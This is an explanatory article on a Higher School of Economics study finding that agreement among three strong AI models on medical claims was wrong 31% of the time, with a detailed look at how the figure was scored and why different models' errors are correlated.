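# The HSE St. Petersburg study of AI models that agree and are wrong about medical claims

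## Why do people put the same health question to several chatbots?

In November 2026 researchers at the St. Petersburg campus of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Russian university, reported that AI models that agree about a health statement are often wrong. In their study, published in *Scientific Reports*, 31% of the verdicts on which three strong models agreed contradicted those of medical experts. Most of these errors looked mild, with the models calling a statement disputed when the experts had labelled it true or false.

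Researchers at the university's Laboratory of Social and Cognitive Informatics set out to test the habit of putting one question to several models and comparing the answers. The university's announcement, which CNews ran as *Ученые НИУ ВШЭ — Санкт-Петербург обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* (2026), describes this as a popular way of checking facts. Elena Artemenko, the laboratory's deputy head, believes that users have lately come to treat a match as proof that the answer is right. Галанина reports in *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, an article in the Russian magazine *Expert*, that Artemenko also thinks trust in these systems is growing faster than their robustness.

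According to the announcement, people started asking several chatbots because they wanted a way to check answers they distrusted. Chatbots can repeat false information and present opinions as facts while sounding convincing. If that explanation is right, the people misled when chatbots agree on a wrong answer are often the more careful users, who did not settle for the first answer.

It is unclear how many people cross-check chatbots this way. The announcement calls the method popular, and Galanina writes that many people are used to it, but neither gives a number. The available figures cover everyone who asks a chatbot about health, including people who use only one.

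### How many people ask chatbots about health

According to the announcement in CNews, more than 64% of Russians have looked for medical information with a chatbot at least once, and 28.1% do so regularly. The announcement attributes both figures to "research" but names no pollster, date or sample size, so readers can't check them against the original survey.

Other Russian figures vary widely. TASS reported a poll of 1,600 adults, apparently from September 2025, in which 51% had used AI for any purpose in the past year. A year later, Балабанова (2026), in *Нейросеть поставила диагноз*, cited Kirill Rodin, a director at the pollster VCIOM, who said that 78% of Russians use neural networks. Коммерсантъ's *Россияне массово спрашивают у нейросетей про здоровье и анализы* (2026) gave the highest figure, reporting that almost 85% of 1,250 people on a platform called Kubiki had asked neural networks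 about health within a year.

These numbers cannot all describe the same population at the same time. People who ask AI about health are a subset of people who use AI, so the share who ask about health can't be 85% if only 78% use AI at all. The most likely explanation is that members of a survey platform spend more time online than the average Russian. The 64% is easier to reconcile with the other figures. It is high compared with the 51% of 2025, but it counts people who have *ever* asked, and AI use has grown since. Combined with Rodin's 78%, it would mean that about four in five users have asked a medical question at some point. That is plausible for late 2026, but the source of the 64% is unknown.

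American figures are lower and better documented. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. In an earlier poll, reported in KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

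The reasons people gave Pew for using chatbots for health information help explain why asking a second one is tempting. The most common reason was speed, with 28% of all adults using chatbots to get health information quickly. A quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 22% because the information costs little or nothing. A second human opinion means another appointment and often another bill, while asking a second chatbot takes half a minute. This explanation is an inference from why people use chatbots at all, since Pew's eight reasons do not include checking one chatbot against another.

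Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% consider it somewhat helpful. But these ratings reflect users' own impressions, and a clear, friendly answer can seem helpful even when it is wrong.

### How a chatbot arrives at a verdict

A chatbot uses a language model, a program that developers have trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could follow. The chatbot picks one and adds it to the passage, then the model predicts again. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred of these steps.

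A model that predicts medical writing well has to reproduce a lot of what that writing contains, and much of what chatbots produce about health is correct. The statement in Naked Capitalism's *Half of AI Health Answers Are Wrong Even Though They Sound Convincing* (2026) that "Language models do not know things" therefore goes a little far. But the basic procedure for generating text has no separate step for checking the finished sentence against the facts. Many chatbots can also search the web, which gives the model new text to continue from but doesn't change how it continues.

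A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, from a bare question to a page of instructions. Its wording can affect the reply. "Do antibiotics help against flu?" leaves both answers open, but "Why do antibiotics help against flu?" wrongly implies that they do, and a model may repeat the error. Two people who believe they have asked the same thing may therefore get different replies, so the HSE researchers tried several versions of their instructions.

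A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model must label a health statement with one word, and its probabilities are 50% for "false", 30% for "disputed" and 20% for "true". At the lowest temperature, it almost always answers "false". At a middling temperature, it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, so ten attempts might give "false" five times, "disputed" three times and "true" twice. Higher temperatures make the three labels more equally likely. Researchers can usually set the temperature, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually cannot and only see that the answer has changed.

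*AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a study of ChatGPT. The lead researcher objected to the chatbot's errors and also to its inconsistency, since it gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

If a user asks the same chatbot a question several times and the verdict keeps changing, the model doesn't strongly favour any one answer, and the user has reason to be wary. A steady verdict is harder to interpret, because a model that gives 95% probability to a wrong label will return that label nearly every time at almost any ordinary sampling setting. Repetition exposes mistakes that come from random sampling, but not those that come from the model's own probabilities. Catching those seems to require a different model, which is what the second chatbot is supposed to provide.

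To find out whether it does, researchers need a task they can score. The HSE team used claim verification, which means judging whether a statement is true, false or disputed. The label a model gives the statement is its verdict. The definition of a health claim can be very broad. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of material in Bangla, includes any statement about diseases and symptoms, their causes, prevention or cure, the effects of foods, medicines and habits, and mental or physical well-being in general. Both "antibiotics cure flu" and "walking is good for the heart" are health claims under this definition.

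As Naked Capitalism points out, people tend to ask chatbots open-ended health questions, such as which supplements are best, and these invite long answers that can mix correct and incorrect information. Claim verification instead gives researchers a one-word answer for each statement, which they can count and compare across models.

They also need a correct answer to compare it with, so medical experts read each statement and assign it to one of the categories. The researchers treat that label as the truth when they score the models. If the experts have labelled "antibiotics cure flu" as false, a model that returns "true" has made an error, and so has one that returns "disputed", because the question is settled. Scoring against expert labels is common practice, and the Bangla study also does it. An "error" is therefore a mismatch between a model's answer and the experts' label. If the experts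 made a mistake, or the statement was worded so loosely that it could be read in two ways, an answer can be marked wrong and still be defensible.

### When a second opinion is worth having

The idea behind cross-checking is sound, and medicine has long relied on it. For example, a man who has felt tired for months sees a doctor, who orders a blood test and diagnoses an underactive thyroid. He then sees a second doctor and does not mention the first. She asks her own questions, orders her own blood test and reaches the same diagnosis.

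A patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors has good reason to believe it. Either doctor might be in a hurry or misread a value, but two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same wrong diagnosis. The second doctor's agreement is informative because she would probably have reached a different conclusion if the first had been wrong.

A second opinion would not help if the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples and the second doctor relied on the first print-out instead of ordering a new test. Both doctors would read the print-out correctly and diagnose a thyroid problem, but they would be wrong because the blood came from someone else. More doctors reading the same print-out would agree with them, and only a new blood sample would reveal the mistake.

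So the number of advisers matters less than whether they are independent, meaning that whatever misleads one does not also mislead the others. The doctors in the second version work for different clinics, may never have met, and may phrase their findings quite differently, but for this purpose they still count as one adviser.

Independence also comes in degrees. The two American polls were run by separate organisations, at different times and with different questions. They found 34% and 32%, and the closeness of the results makes both more believable. But both polls include only people who are willing to answer surveys. If such people use chatbots more than others do, both figures are too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

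Several chatbots look like separate doctors because different companies build them, they have different names, and they word their answers differently. Alexander Ilyin, who heads the company P-DATA, argues in Galanina's article that language models are not independent experts, since they have learned from overlapping collections of text and often have the same gaps. Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, adds in the same article that chatbots with different brand names do not necessarily base their answers on different grounds.

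Both men are outside commentators, and overlapping training texts do not by themselves show that models will miss each other's mistakes. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook can still catch each other's errors, and two models trained on much of the same text might do so as well. Measuring how often they fail to requires testing them on statements whose correct answers are already known. The HSE researchers did this with ten models and 108 statements.

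## What did the researchers do, and what does the 31% count?

This account of the HSE study is based on the university's announcement and press reports. Most of the detail comes from Галанина's article in *Expert*.

### The 108 statements

The statements cover vaccination, genetically modified food, healthy living and fitness, alternative medicine, and vitamins, which the announcement describes as the most common health topics on the Russian internet. All are general claims of the kind that circulate online, so the results have little bearing on the quarter of American adults in the Pew survey who use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

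According to Галанина, 26% of the 108 statements were disputed. That must be 28 statements, because 27 would be 25% and 29 would round to 27%. The other 80 were settled, meaning the experts had labelled them true or false. Галанина does not report how many of the 80 were true, how many experts did the labelling, or what they did when they disagreed.

Artemenko, the laboratory's deputy head, had earlier published a similar test on people. In *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication*, Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii (2026) had 1,843 participants judge whether health statements were true, and let them look things up elsewhere. Those who put more effort into checking tended to judge more accurately. Media professionals gained more from checking than laypeople, while the results for medical professionals were inconsistent.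 Offering some participants money for accurate answers increased neither their effort nor their accuracy. If payment doesn't get people to check more, a check that takes half a minute is attractive, provided it works.

### From 108 statements to about 90,000 ratings

Suppose one of the statements was "antibiotics cure flu". The researchers would give it to a model in Russian and in English, with four different instructions in each language, and send each version three times. A rating is the label in a single reply, so one model would produce 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 ratings of the statement. Ten models would produce 240, and repeating this for all 108 statements brings the total to 25,920.

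Галанина gives the total as about 90,000 ratings, roughly three and a half times the 25,920 that a single temperature would give, because the researchers repeated the procedure at several temperatures. She does not say how many. Three temperatures for every model would give 77,760 ratings and four would give 103,680, neither of which is close to 90,000. Some models may have run at more temperatures than others. For example, five models at four temperatures and five at three would give 90,720. Some commercial models don't let users change the temperature, which would make an uneven design hard to avoid. The researchers may instead have used four temperatures throughout and discarded unusable replies.

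The three repeats show whether a model gives the same label when nothing has changed. Varying the temperature shows whether a result appears only at one level of randomness.

Testing in two languages matters because models have usually learned from much more English text than Russian. The benchmark study *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about vaccines and found an average accuracy of 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. But the questions were not the same in each language, and 71% were in English, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. The HSE researchers avoided this problem by using the same statements in both languages. Garg and Fetzer (2025) took a similar approach on a larger scale, translating 1,975 legally authorised nutrition and health claims into 21 languages.

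The vaccine study also shows why one instruction is not enough: a researcher who uses only one could mistake its effect for a property of the model. The study compared plain questions with "few-shot" prompts, which first show the model a few questions with their answers, and "chain-of-thought" prompts, which tell it to reason step by step before it answers. Few-shot prompts multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.17, and chain-of-thought prompts multiplied them by 0.79. For a model that gets 84% of plain questions right, that would mean about 86% with examples and 81% with step-by-step reasoning.

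Галанина's article does not include the content of the four HSE instructions. She describes how the models explained their verdict on a statement about rosehip decoction, so at least some replies included reasons as well as a label. She gives no separate results for the two languages, the five topics or the four instructions.

### Turning many ratings into one verdict

The 90,000 ratings work out to about 83 per model for each statement. To check whether three models agree, the researchers had to reduce each model's 83 labels to a single verdict. The press reports don't include the method they used, which affects what "agree" means.

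The simplest rule for turning a model's repeated ratings into one verdict is to take the most common label. Under this rule, a model that rates a statement "disputed" 45 times and "false" 38 times has a verdict of "disputed". If two other models split the same way, the verdict would count as unanimous. But a user who asked each of the three models once would get "disputed" from all three only about 16% of the time, and would get conflicting answers about three times in four. If each model had instead answered "disputed" 80 times out of 83, the user would get that answer from all three about 90% of the time.

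Alternatively, the researchers may have compared the models under one fixed set of conditions, such as one language (Russian), one instruction and the lowest temperature. The verdicts would then be closer to what a user sees, but a different instruction might have changed the number of agreements.

The headline result concerns only the three models that the researchers considered strongest, one of 120 possible groups of three from the ten models. Галанина does not name any of the ten or say how the researchers measured strength. If they picked the three that scored best on these 108 statements, some of that success was probably luck, and the same three would do slightly worse on new statements. Choosing them from a general ranking of models would avoid this problem. Either way, the three are probably better than many of the free chatbots that people compare at home, although models released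 since the test may be better still.

### What the 31% is a share of

The three models gave the same verdict on 90 of the 108 statements, or 83%. Of those 90 verdicts, 62 matched the expert label and 28 did not. The figure of 28 comes from Beskromny, one of the outside commentators in Галанина's article, and it is the only count out of 90 that rounds to the published 31%.

The 31% is a share of the unanimous verdicts. The 28 wrong unanimous verdicts make up 26% of all 108 statements. There were also 28 disputed statements, but the matching number is a coincidence. At least 26 of the 28 wrong verdicts concerned statements that the experts considered settled.

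The researchers scored one-word verdicts on a fixed list of statements, and the 31% excludes the 18 statements on which the models disagreed. That figure therefore doesn't measure how much of what chatbots say about health is wrong.

A user who put all 108 statements to these three models and received the same verdicts as the researchers would have been warned by the models' disagreement on those 18 statements. On another 28, all three models would have agreed on a wrong verdict. The researchers call this effect a "consensus mirage", meaning agreement that looks like confirmation but is wrong.

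A user who relied on the three models' unanimous verdicts would have done better than one who asked a single one of these models, on average, by between almost nothing and about 11 percentage points. This range is inferred from the published counts and assumes that each model gave one verdict per statement. When the models agreed, their verdict matched the experts' label 69% of the time (62 of 90 statements). On each of the 18 statements where they disagreed, at most two models can have been right. Their average accuracy on all 108 statements was therefore at least 57% (62 of 108) and at most 69% (74 of 108).

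### How precise the figure is

Ninety verdicts are a small sample, so the 31% is uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate that uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 41%. Roughly speaking, another set of similar statements could plausibly have produced a share of wrong unanimous verdicts anywhere in that range. Even 22% would be a lot of errors for a method that people use as confirmation.

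The interval reflects only chance variation in which statements ended up in the test. It is calculated as if the statements were a random sample and every expert label were correct.

The 90,000 ratings do not make the interval any narrower. By asking a model about the same statement 83 times, the researchers learn a lot about how it handles that statement, but very little about how it would handle another one. To halve the interval's width, they would need about four times as many statements.

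Besides the nutrition claims, Garg and Fetzer tested seven models on 9,088 public-health claims that journalists had already vetted, far more than the HSE researchers used. With that many verdicts, a share of 31% would be uncertain by only about one percentage point in either direction. Garg and Fetzer could work on that scale because they took their correct answers from existing registers and fact-checks, while the HSE researchers needed medical experts to sort every statement into three categories, which takes more work per statement.

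The small sample would also limit any comparison between topics. If the 90 unanimous verdicts were spread evenly, each topic would have 18. Six errors among 18 verdicts is 33%, with an interval of 16% to 56%, so vaccination could look twice as error-prone as vitamins by chance alone.

### Most of the errors were a wrong "disputed"

According to Beskromny, in 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts the models called a statement disputed when the experts had labelled it true or false. In the other two, the models must have all answered "true" or all answered "false" when the experts had chosen either the opposite label or "disputed". So at most two of the 90 unanimous verdicts, or 2% (95% interval about 1% to 8%), called a true statement false or a false one true.

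A user should therefore read a unanimous "disputed" very differently from a unanimous "true" or "false". The size of the difference can be calculated from the published counts, although the result is again an inference.

All three models called a statement disputed 26 times when the experts considered it settled. The corpus contained only 28 disputed statements, so all three can have correctly called a statement disputed at most 28 times. Their unanimous "disputed" answers were therefore right at most 52% of the time (28 of 54).

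The definite verdicts were right much more often. If at most 54 of the 90 unanimous verdicts were "disputed", at least 36 were "true" or "false". Only two of those were wrong, so at least 94% (34 of 36) were right. This sample is also small, and the interval around 94% runs from about 82% to 98%. But it does not overlap with the interval around 52%, which runs from about 39% to 65%.

Consistent with this, Галанина reports that the models used "disputed" in nearly 60% of cases, although only 26% of the statements were disputed. She does not say what counts as a case. The sentence comes directly after the result for the three strongest models, which suggests that the cases are their 90 unanimous verdicts. But it describes a general tendency of AI to doubt, so the cases could equally be all 90,000 ratings by the ten models.

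If it refers to the unanimous verdicts, about 53 of the 90 were "disputed", and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Unanimous verdict | Matched the experts | Did not match | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Disputed" | 27 | 26 | 53 | 51% |
| "True" or "false" | 35 | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| All | 62 | 28 | 90 | 69% |

On this reading, the three models agreed on "disputed" for 27 of the 28 statements that really were disputed, but only because they applied the label so freely that it also covered 26 of the 80 settled statements.

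If the 60% refers to all the ratings, more than half of the "disputed" ratings must have been wrong. Even if the ten models had rated every disputed statement "disputed" every time, those ratings would account for only 26% of the total. The remaining 33% or so would be "disputed" ratings of settled statements, which means the models would have withheld a definite answer in at least 44% of their ratings of settled statements. The overuse of "disputed" would then be a pattern across the ten models as a group, including those that the researchers did not count among the strongest.

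Because the errors are so concentrated, the 31% also depends on the mix of statements in the test. A model that answers "disputed" too readily is still right about statements that really are disputed, so the error rate would have been lower if the corpus had contained more of them. In the counts behind the table, about 63 of the 90 unanimous verdicts concerned settled statements, and about 28 of those 63 were wrong, or 44%. That figure is more relevant than the 31% to someone checking a claim on which doctors agree, but it holds only if the 60% refers to the unanimous verdicts.

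## Were the models wrong, or were the labels?

In 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts, the models classified a settled statement as disputed. Whether these were real mistakes depends on how well the experts sorted the statements and whether the experts and the models used "disputed" in the same way.

### The rosehip statement

The press coverage describes only one of these disagreements in any detail. It concerns rosehip decoction, a sour drink that many Russians make by simmering the fruit of wild roses in water. Галанина reports that the experts labelled the statement "rosehip decoction raises blood sugar" false, while the models classified it as disputed. The models' explanations included the possibility that blood sugar might rise if someone took the drink with sugar or honey. Many of the models also cited research in which rosehip had a neutral or helpful effect on how the body handles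 glucose.

The experts have a good case for the label "false". The statement mentions no sweetener, so most readers would take it to be about the decoction itself. If possible additions counted, "water raises blood sugar" would be disputed too, because people can stir honey into water. The research the models cited also supports "false" if it shows that rosehip has no effect on glucose or improves it. The models seem to have had the relevant facts and still picked the wrong label. Gennady Guryanov, who directs a Russian non-profit for AI development, makes a similar point about the whole study in Galanina's article. He says the problem may lie in how a model reaches its final decision, and not only in gaps in its knowledge.

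In the models' defence, short popular statements leave out a lot, and this one doesn't specify the quantity, the recipe or who is drinking. Many people sweeten rosehip decoction, and shops sell rosehip as a sugary syrup. A person with diabetes who asks about the drink needs to know about the honey, and a careful doctor would probably mention it. But the doctor would still answer "no, as long as you don't sweeten it", so the warning belongs in the explanation and is a poor reason to change the label.

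Read very literally, the statement is partly true, because rosehips contain some sugar. Suppose a cup takes 10 grams of dried rosehips, a fifth of that weight is sugar, and all of it dissolves. The drink would then contain 2 grams of sugar, compared with roughly 6 in a teaspoon of honey. That might raise blood sugar by an amount that a home meter could easily miss. In labeling the statement "false", the experts treated that rise as zero, as most people would.

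The clinical evidence is second-hand. Галанина does not name the studies that the models cited, and language models sometimes invent references. Even real trials might have tested rosehip powder or a concentrated extract, which would be weaker evidence about a decoction. The main reasons to label the statement "false" are therefore the experts' judgement and the plain drink's likely low sugar content. Those are probably enough for this statement, but it is weak evidence about the other labels, because an example in a press article is likely to be easy to explain.

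### What "disputed" can mean

The Russian label, *спорно*, can mean either that people disagree about a question or that a remark sounds doubtful. Neither the university's announcement nor Галанина's article includes the definition the experts used or specifies whether the models received the same one. At least four definitions are possible, and they lead to different labels.

"Disputed" could mean that experts disagree. A panel of doctors can measure this directly, for example by calling a statement disputed when at least a third of them dissent from the majority. The rosehip statement would then count as false unless at least that many doctors believed it.

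It could also mean that the evidence is weak or mixed, regardless of what experts think. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of 7,409 medical claims taken from AI answers, uses labels of this general kind. Its creators searched the web for evidence on each claim and labeled the claim by how far that evidence supports or refutes it. Under such a definition, the label can change with the search results. A page about sweetened rosehip syrup and a trial of plain rosehip could lead to different labels.

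A third possibility is that the answer depends on conditions, as the models argued about rosehip. Regulators deal with this by writing the conditions down. The EU register, one of Garg and Fetzer's sources for authorised claims, lists conditions of use beside each health claim. For instance, a food must contain enough vitamin C before its producer may advertise that the vitamin contributes to normal immune function. Statements that circulate online don't list conditions, so a reader who looks for exceptions will nearly always find one.

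Finally, a model might answer "disputed" because it is unsure, although the label is supposed to describe the state of the question. This may happen when the model has no separate way to express doubt. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a fact-checking test in several languages, gave models a separate answer for uncertainty. Its prompts asked for "true" or "false" and told the models to answer "no verdict" if they could not decide.

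Applied to three simple statements, the definitions give these labels:

| If "disputed" means that ... | "Antibiotics cure flu" | "Rosehip decoction raises blood sugar" | "Walking is good for the heart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| experts disagree | False | False, unless many doctors believe it | True |
| the evidence is weak or mixed | False | False or disputed, depending on how much evidence is enough | True |
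| the answer depends on conditions | False | Disputed, because of the honey | Disputed, because some heart patients should rest |
| the model is unsure | Varies by model | Varies by model | Varies by model |

If the experts used "disputed" to mean that experts disagree, and the models used it to mean that a claim depends on conditions, both could have applied their own definition consistently and still differed on dozens of statements. In most of those cases, the models would have answered "disputed" and the experts "true" or "false", which matches the results. But if the researchers defined the label for the models, the same pattern means that the models failed to follow the definition.

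### How much doctors disagree with one another

In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement between doctors on a harder task, diagnosing patients from written chats. In half of the 360 chats, two experts acted out a prepared scenario, one as the patient and one as the physician. In the other half, an actor played the patient and a language model played the physician. Seven resident physicians and eight language models then read all the chats and gave up to three diagnoses for each.

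Two doctors may word the same diagnosis differently, so the researchers trained a program to decide whether two diagnoses matched. They tested it on 1,469 pairs that medical experts had judged. The program found 90% of the real matches, and 91% of the matches it reported were real.

The main score is a ratio:

*score = average agreement between the model and a physician ÷ average agreement between two physicians*

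A score above 1 means that the model agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with one another. When only the first diagnosis counted, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.88. When one shared diagnosis among the three was enough, the scores were 1.16, 1.13 and 0.92, and six of the eight models scored above 1. If two physicians shared a diagnosis in 60% of chats, for example, a score of 1.16 would mean that DeepSeek-V3 shared one with the average physician in about 70%.

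A model can agree with doctors more than they agree among themselves. For example, if four of seven doctors diagnose gastritis and the other three each name a different illness, 6 of the 21 possible pairs of doctors agree, or 29%. A model that also answers "gastritis" agrees with four of the seven doctors, or 57%. That is twice the doctors' rate, so its score is 2. The patient may still have one of the other three illnesses, so a high score shows that a model is close to typical medical opinion but not that it is right.

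A physician might also agree often with one colleague and rarely with another, while a given model agreed fairly evenly with all seven physicians. The spread in agreement was sometimes several times larger among the physicians than for a model. Kopanichuk and colleagues warn that a model's plain accuracy could change several-fold depending on which physician supplied the correct answers.

None of this gives an error rate for the HSE labels. A doctor who reads a chat can choose from thousands of diagnoses, while the HSE experts had only three labels and could look up published evidence, so they probably agreed much more often. The experiment by Artemenko and colleagues is closer to the HSE task. Its results for medical professionals were inconsistent, and the researchers concluded that knowledge of a field is not a universal safeguard against misinformation. But that result concerns the benefit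 of checking, not how often two doctors choose the same label.

The HSE researchers could settle the matter with a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two experts each label 26% of statements disputed and split the rest evenly between true and false. They would agree on about 34% of statements by chance. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. Kopanichuk and colleagues found kappa too coarse for comparing diagnoses, partly because it treats two closely related illnesses as complete disagreement. That objection is much weaker with only three labels. The press coverage of the HSE study doesn't include any agreement rate.

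Publishing the individual answers would be even better, because other researchers could then test different ways of combining them. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) continued the work on diagnosis in *Beyond Majority Voting* and released the 360 dialogues in de-identified form.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with perfect labels, the 31% would depend on the scoring rule. The researchers counted any verdict that didn't exactly match the label as a full error. A more lenient rule could count only reversals, in which the models call a false statement true or a true one false. Under that rule, at most two of the 90 unanimous verdicts would be errors, and possibly none.

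A compromise is to treat the labels as a scale with "disputed" in the middle and count a mistake of one step as half an error. The 26 wrong "disputed" verdicts then count as 13 errors, and the other two verdicts add one to two more.

The rules can be compared by applying them to an imaginary model that answers "disputed" to all 108 statements without reading them:

| Scoring rule | Error rate in the 90 unanimous verdicts | Error rate of a model that always answers "disputed" |
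|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31% | 74% |
| Half an error for one step | 16–17% | 37% |
| Reversals only | 0–2% | 0% |

Counting only reversals as errors gives the imaginary model a perfect score, although nobody could learn anything from its answers. The rule is therefore a poor measure of whether models can verify claims. It does measure how often all three models endorse a falsehood or reject a truth, which is a narrower question but matters for safety.

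Counting half-errors makes sense only if a disputed statement lies between true and false. This works if "disputed" means that the evidence is mixed, but it works badly if the label means that the answer depends on conditions. The claim that rosehip decoction raises blood sugar, for example, isn't half true of plain decoction. Exact match avoids this assumption, and it suits people who ask several chatbots whether a claim is true. If all the models wrongly reply "disputed", these people don't get the answer and may also come away with a false impression.

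### How far wrong labels could lower the 31%

Suppose the experts made occasional slips, unrelated to the models' mistakes, and that a wrong label was equally likely to be either of the other two. When the models are right and the label is wrong, the study records an error that did not happen. In the rarer case where the models and the experts make the same mistake, the study misses a real one. If *m* is the measured error rate, *e* the share of wrong labels and *r* the models' real error rate, then

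*m = (1 − r) × e + r × (1 − e/2)*

which rearranges to

*r = (m − e) ÷ (1 − 1.5e)*

The measured error rate, *m*, is 31%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the real rate would be 28%. It would be 25% if 10% were wrong, and 16% if 20% were wrong. If the experts' mistakes were due to ordinary carelessness and affected no more than one statement in ten, at least a quarter of the unanimous verdicts were probably wrong.

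Such slips also don't explain why the errors are so lopsided. Careless experts would sometimes mark a settled statement as disputed, and competent models would then be counted as wrong for answering "true" or "false", but that happened at most twice.

The error rate could fall much further if a new panel consistently used a broader definition of "disputed". If the panel moved 10 of the 26 statements from "true" or "false" to "disputed" and changed nothing else, the rate would fall to 20%. Moving 13 would bring it to 17%, and the panel would have to move 20 to get it below 10%. Moving all 26 would leave 2%, but half of the 108 statements would then be disputed, and the original experts would have been wrong about a third of the statements they considered settled. That is quite possible if "disputed" means that somebody could think of an exception, but hard to believe if it means that doctors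 disagree.

A second panel could show which of these is closer to the truth if its members worked from a written definition and could not see the first panel's labels or the models' verdicts. *MedFact* reduced the human work by having a language model propose preliminary labels first. That would be a bad choice here because doctors who saw a model's "disputed" label might be inclined to accept it, which would bias the test in the models' favour.

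The panel should also relabel all 108 statements. If it relabelled only the 28 errors, its changes could lower the error rate but never raise it, even though the experts and the models may both have been wrong on some of the 62 matches. If the new doctors independently gave most of the same 26 "true" and "false" labels, the models were probably wrong on those statements. If the doctors disagreed with one another on many of them, those statements were less settled than the scoring assumed.

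Even if a second panel agreed unanimously, its verdict would not show whether the models had misjudged the medicine or misread the wording. The researchers could find out by adding the missing condition and asking the models again. If the models answered "false" to "rosehip decoction without sugar or honey raises blood sugar", the vague wording would have caused the original error. If they still answered "disputed", the honey was not the real reason for their verdict.

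## Why do different models make the same mistake?

If the expert labels are right, the three strongest models made the same mistake on 28 of 108 statements. This would happen far less often if their errors were independent, and Condorcet's jury theorem helps to calculate how much less often.

### What independent mistakes would look like

The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the voters err independently. The theorem states that the majority is then right more often than a single voter, and that its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

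*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. If *p* is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such voters, it would be right 92% of the time.

The formula multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is valid only if one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If the voters all relied on one source, like the doctors with the shared print-out, taking a vote would not make them more accurate.

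People who cross-check chatbots usually wait for all of them to agree. The HSE test had three labels instead of two, so each statement had two wrong labels. If three models are each right 70% of the time, an illustrative figure, and err independently, all three are right on 0.7³, or 34.3%, of statements. If their errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, each model picks a given wrong label 15% of the time, and all three pick the same one on 2 × 0.15³, or about 0.7%, of statements. They agree about 35% of the time and are wrong in about 2% of those cases. If every error falls on a single label, all three are wrong together on 0.3³, or 2.7%, of statements. They agree 37% of the time and are wrong in about 7% of those cases.

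The press coverage doesn't include the real models' accuracies, but the published counts put their average between 57% and 69%. The lower figure gives independence its best chance of explaining the result:

| Three models | All three agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 70% accurate, errors split evenly | 35% | 2% |
| Independent, 70% accurate, errors on one label | 37% | 7% |
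| Independent, 57% accurate, errors on one label | 27% | 29% |
| HSE study | 83% | 31% |

Independent models that are right only 57% of the time could come close to the 31% error rate among agreed statements. But they would agree on only about 29 of the 108 statements and be wrong together on about eight, while the real models agreed on 90 and were wrong together on 28. The real models' errors were correlated, meaning that they made mistakes on the same statements more often than chance would produce.

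A single unanimous mistake is much weaker evidence that models' errors are related. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,708 claims from a Chinese rumour-checking platform. All four called a false claim about rice-washing water true. The models were right on 82% to 87% of claims, and the prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so any models that were wrong about a claim automatically agreed with one another. Multiplying the four error rates gives about 0.04%, or roughly one claim in 2,708, so even four unrelated models would probably have made about one unanimous mistake like this.

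That calculation treats all claims as equally hard, which they aren't. Tan and colleagues found the highest error rates on food and nutrition. If some questions are hard for all models, even models with nothing in common will fail on the same ones. Correlated errors could therefore have several causes, including how hard the questions are.

### How much models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, run by the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared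 with 13% at random.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by picking at random, because exam writers usually make one wrong option more tempting than the others. Two students who have never met may choose the same one for that reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this agreement to such tempting options.

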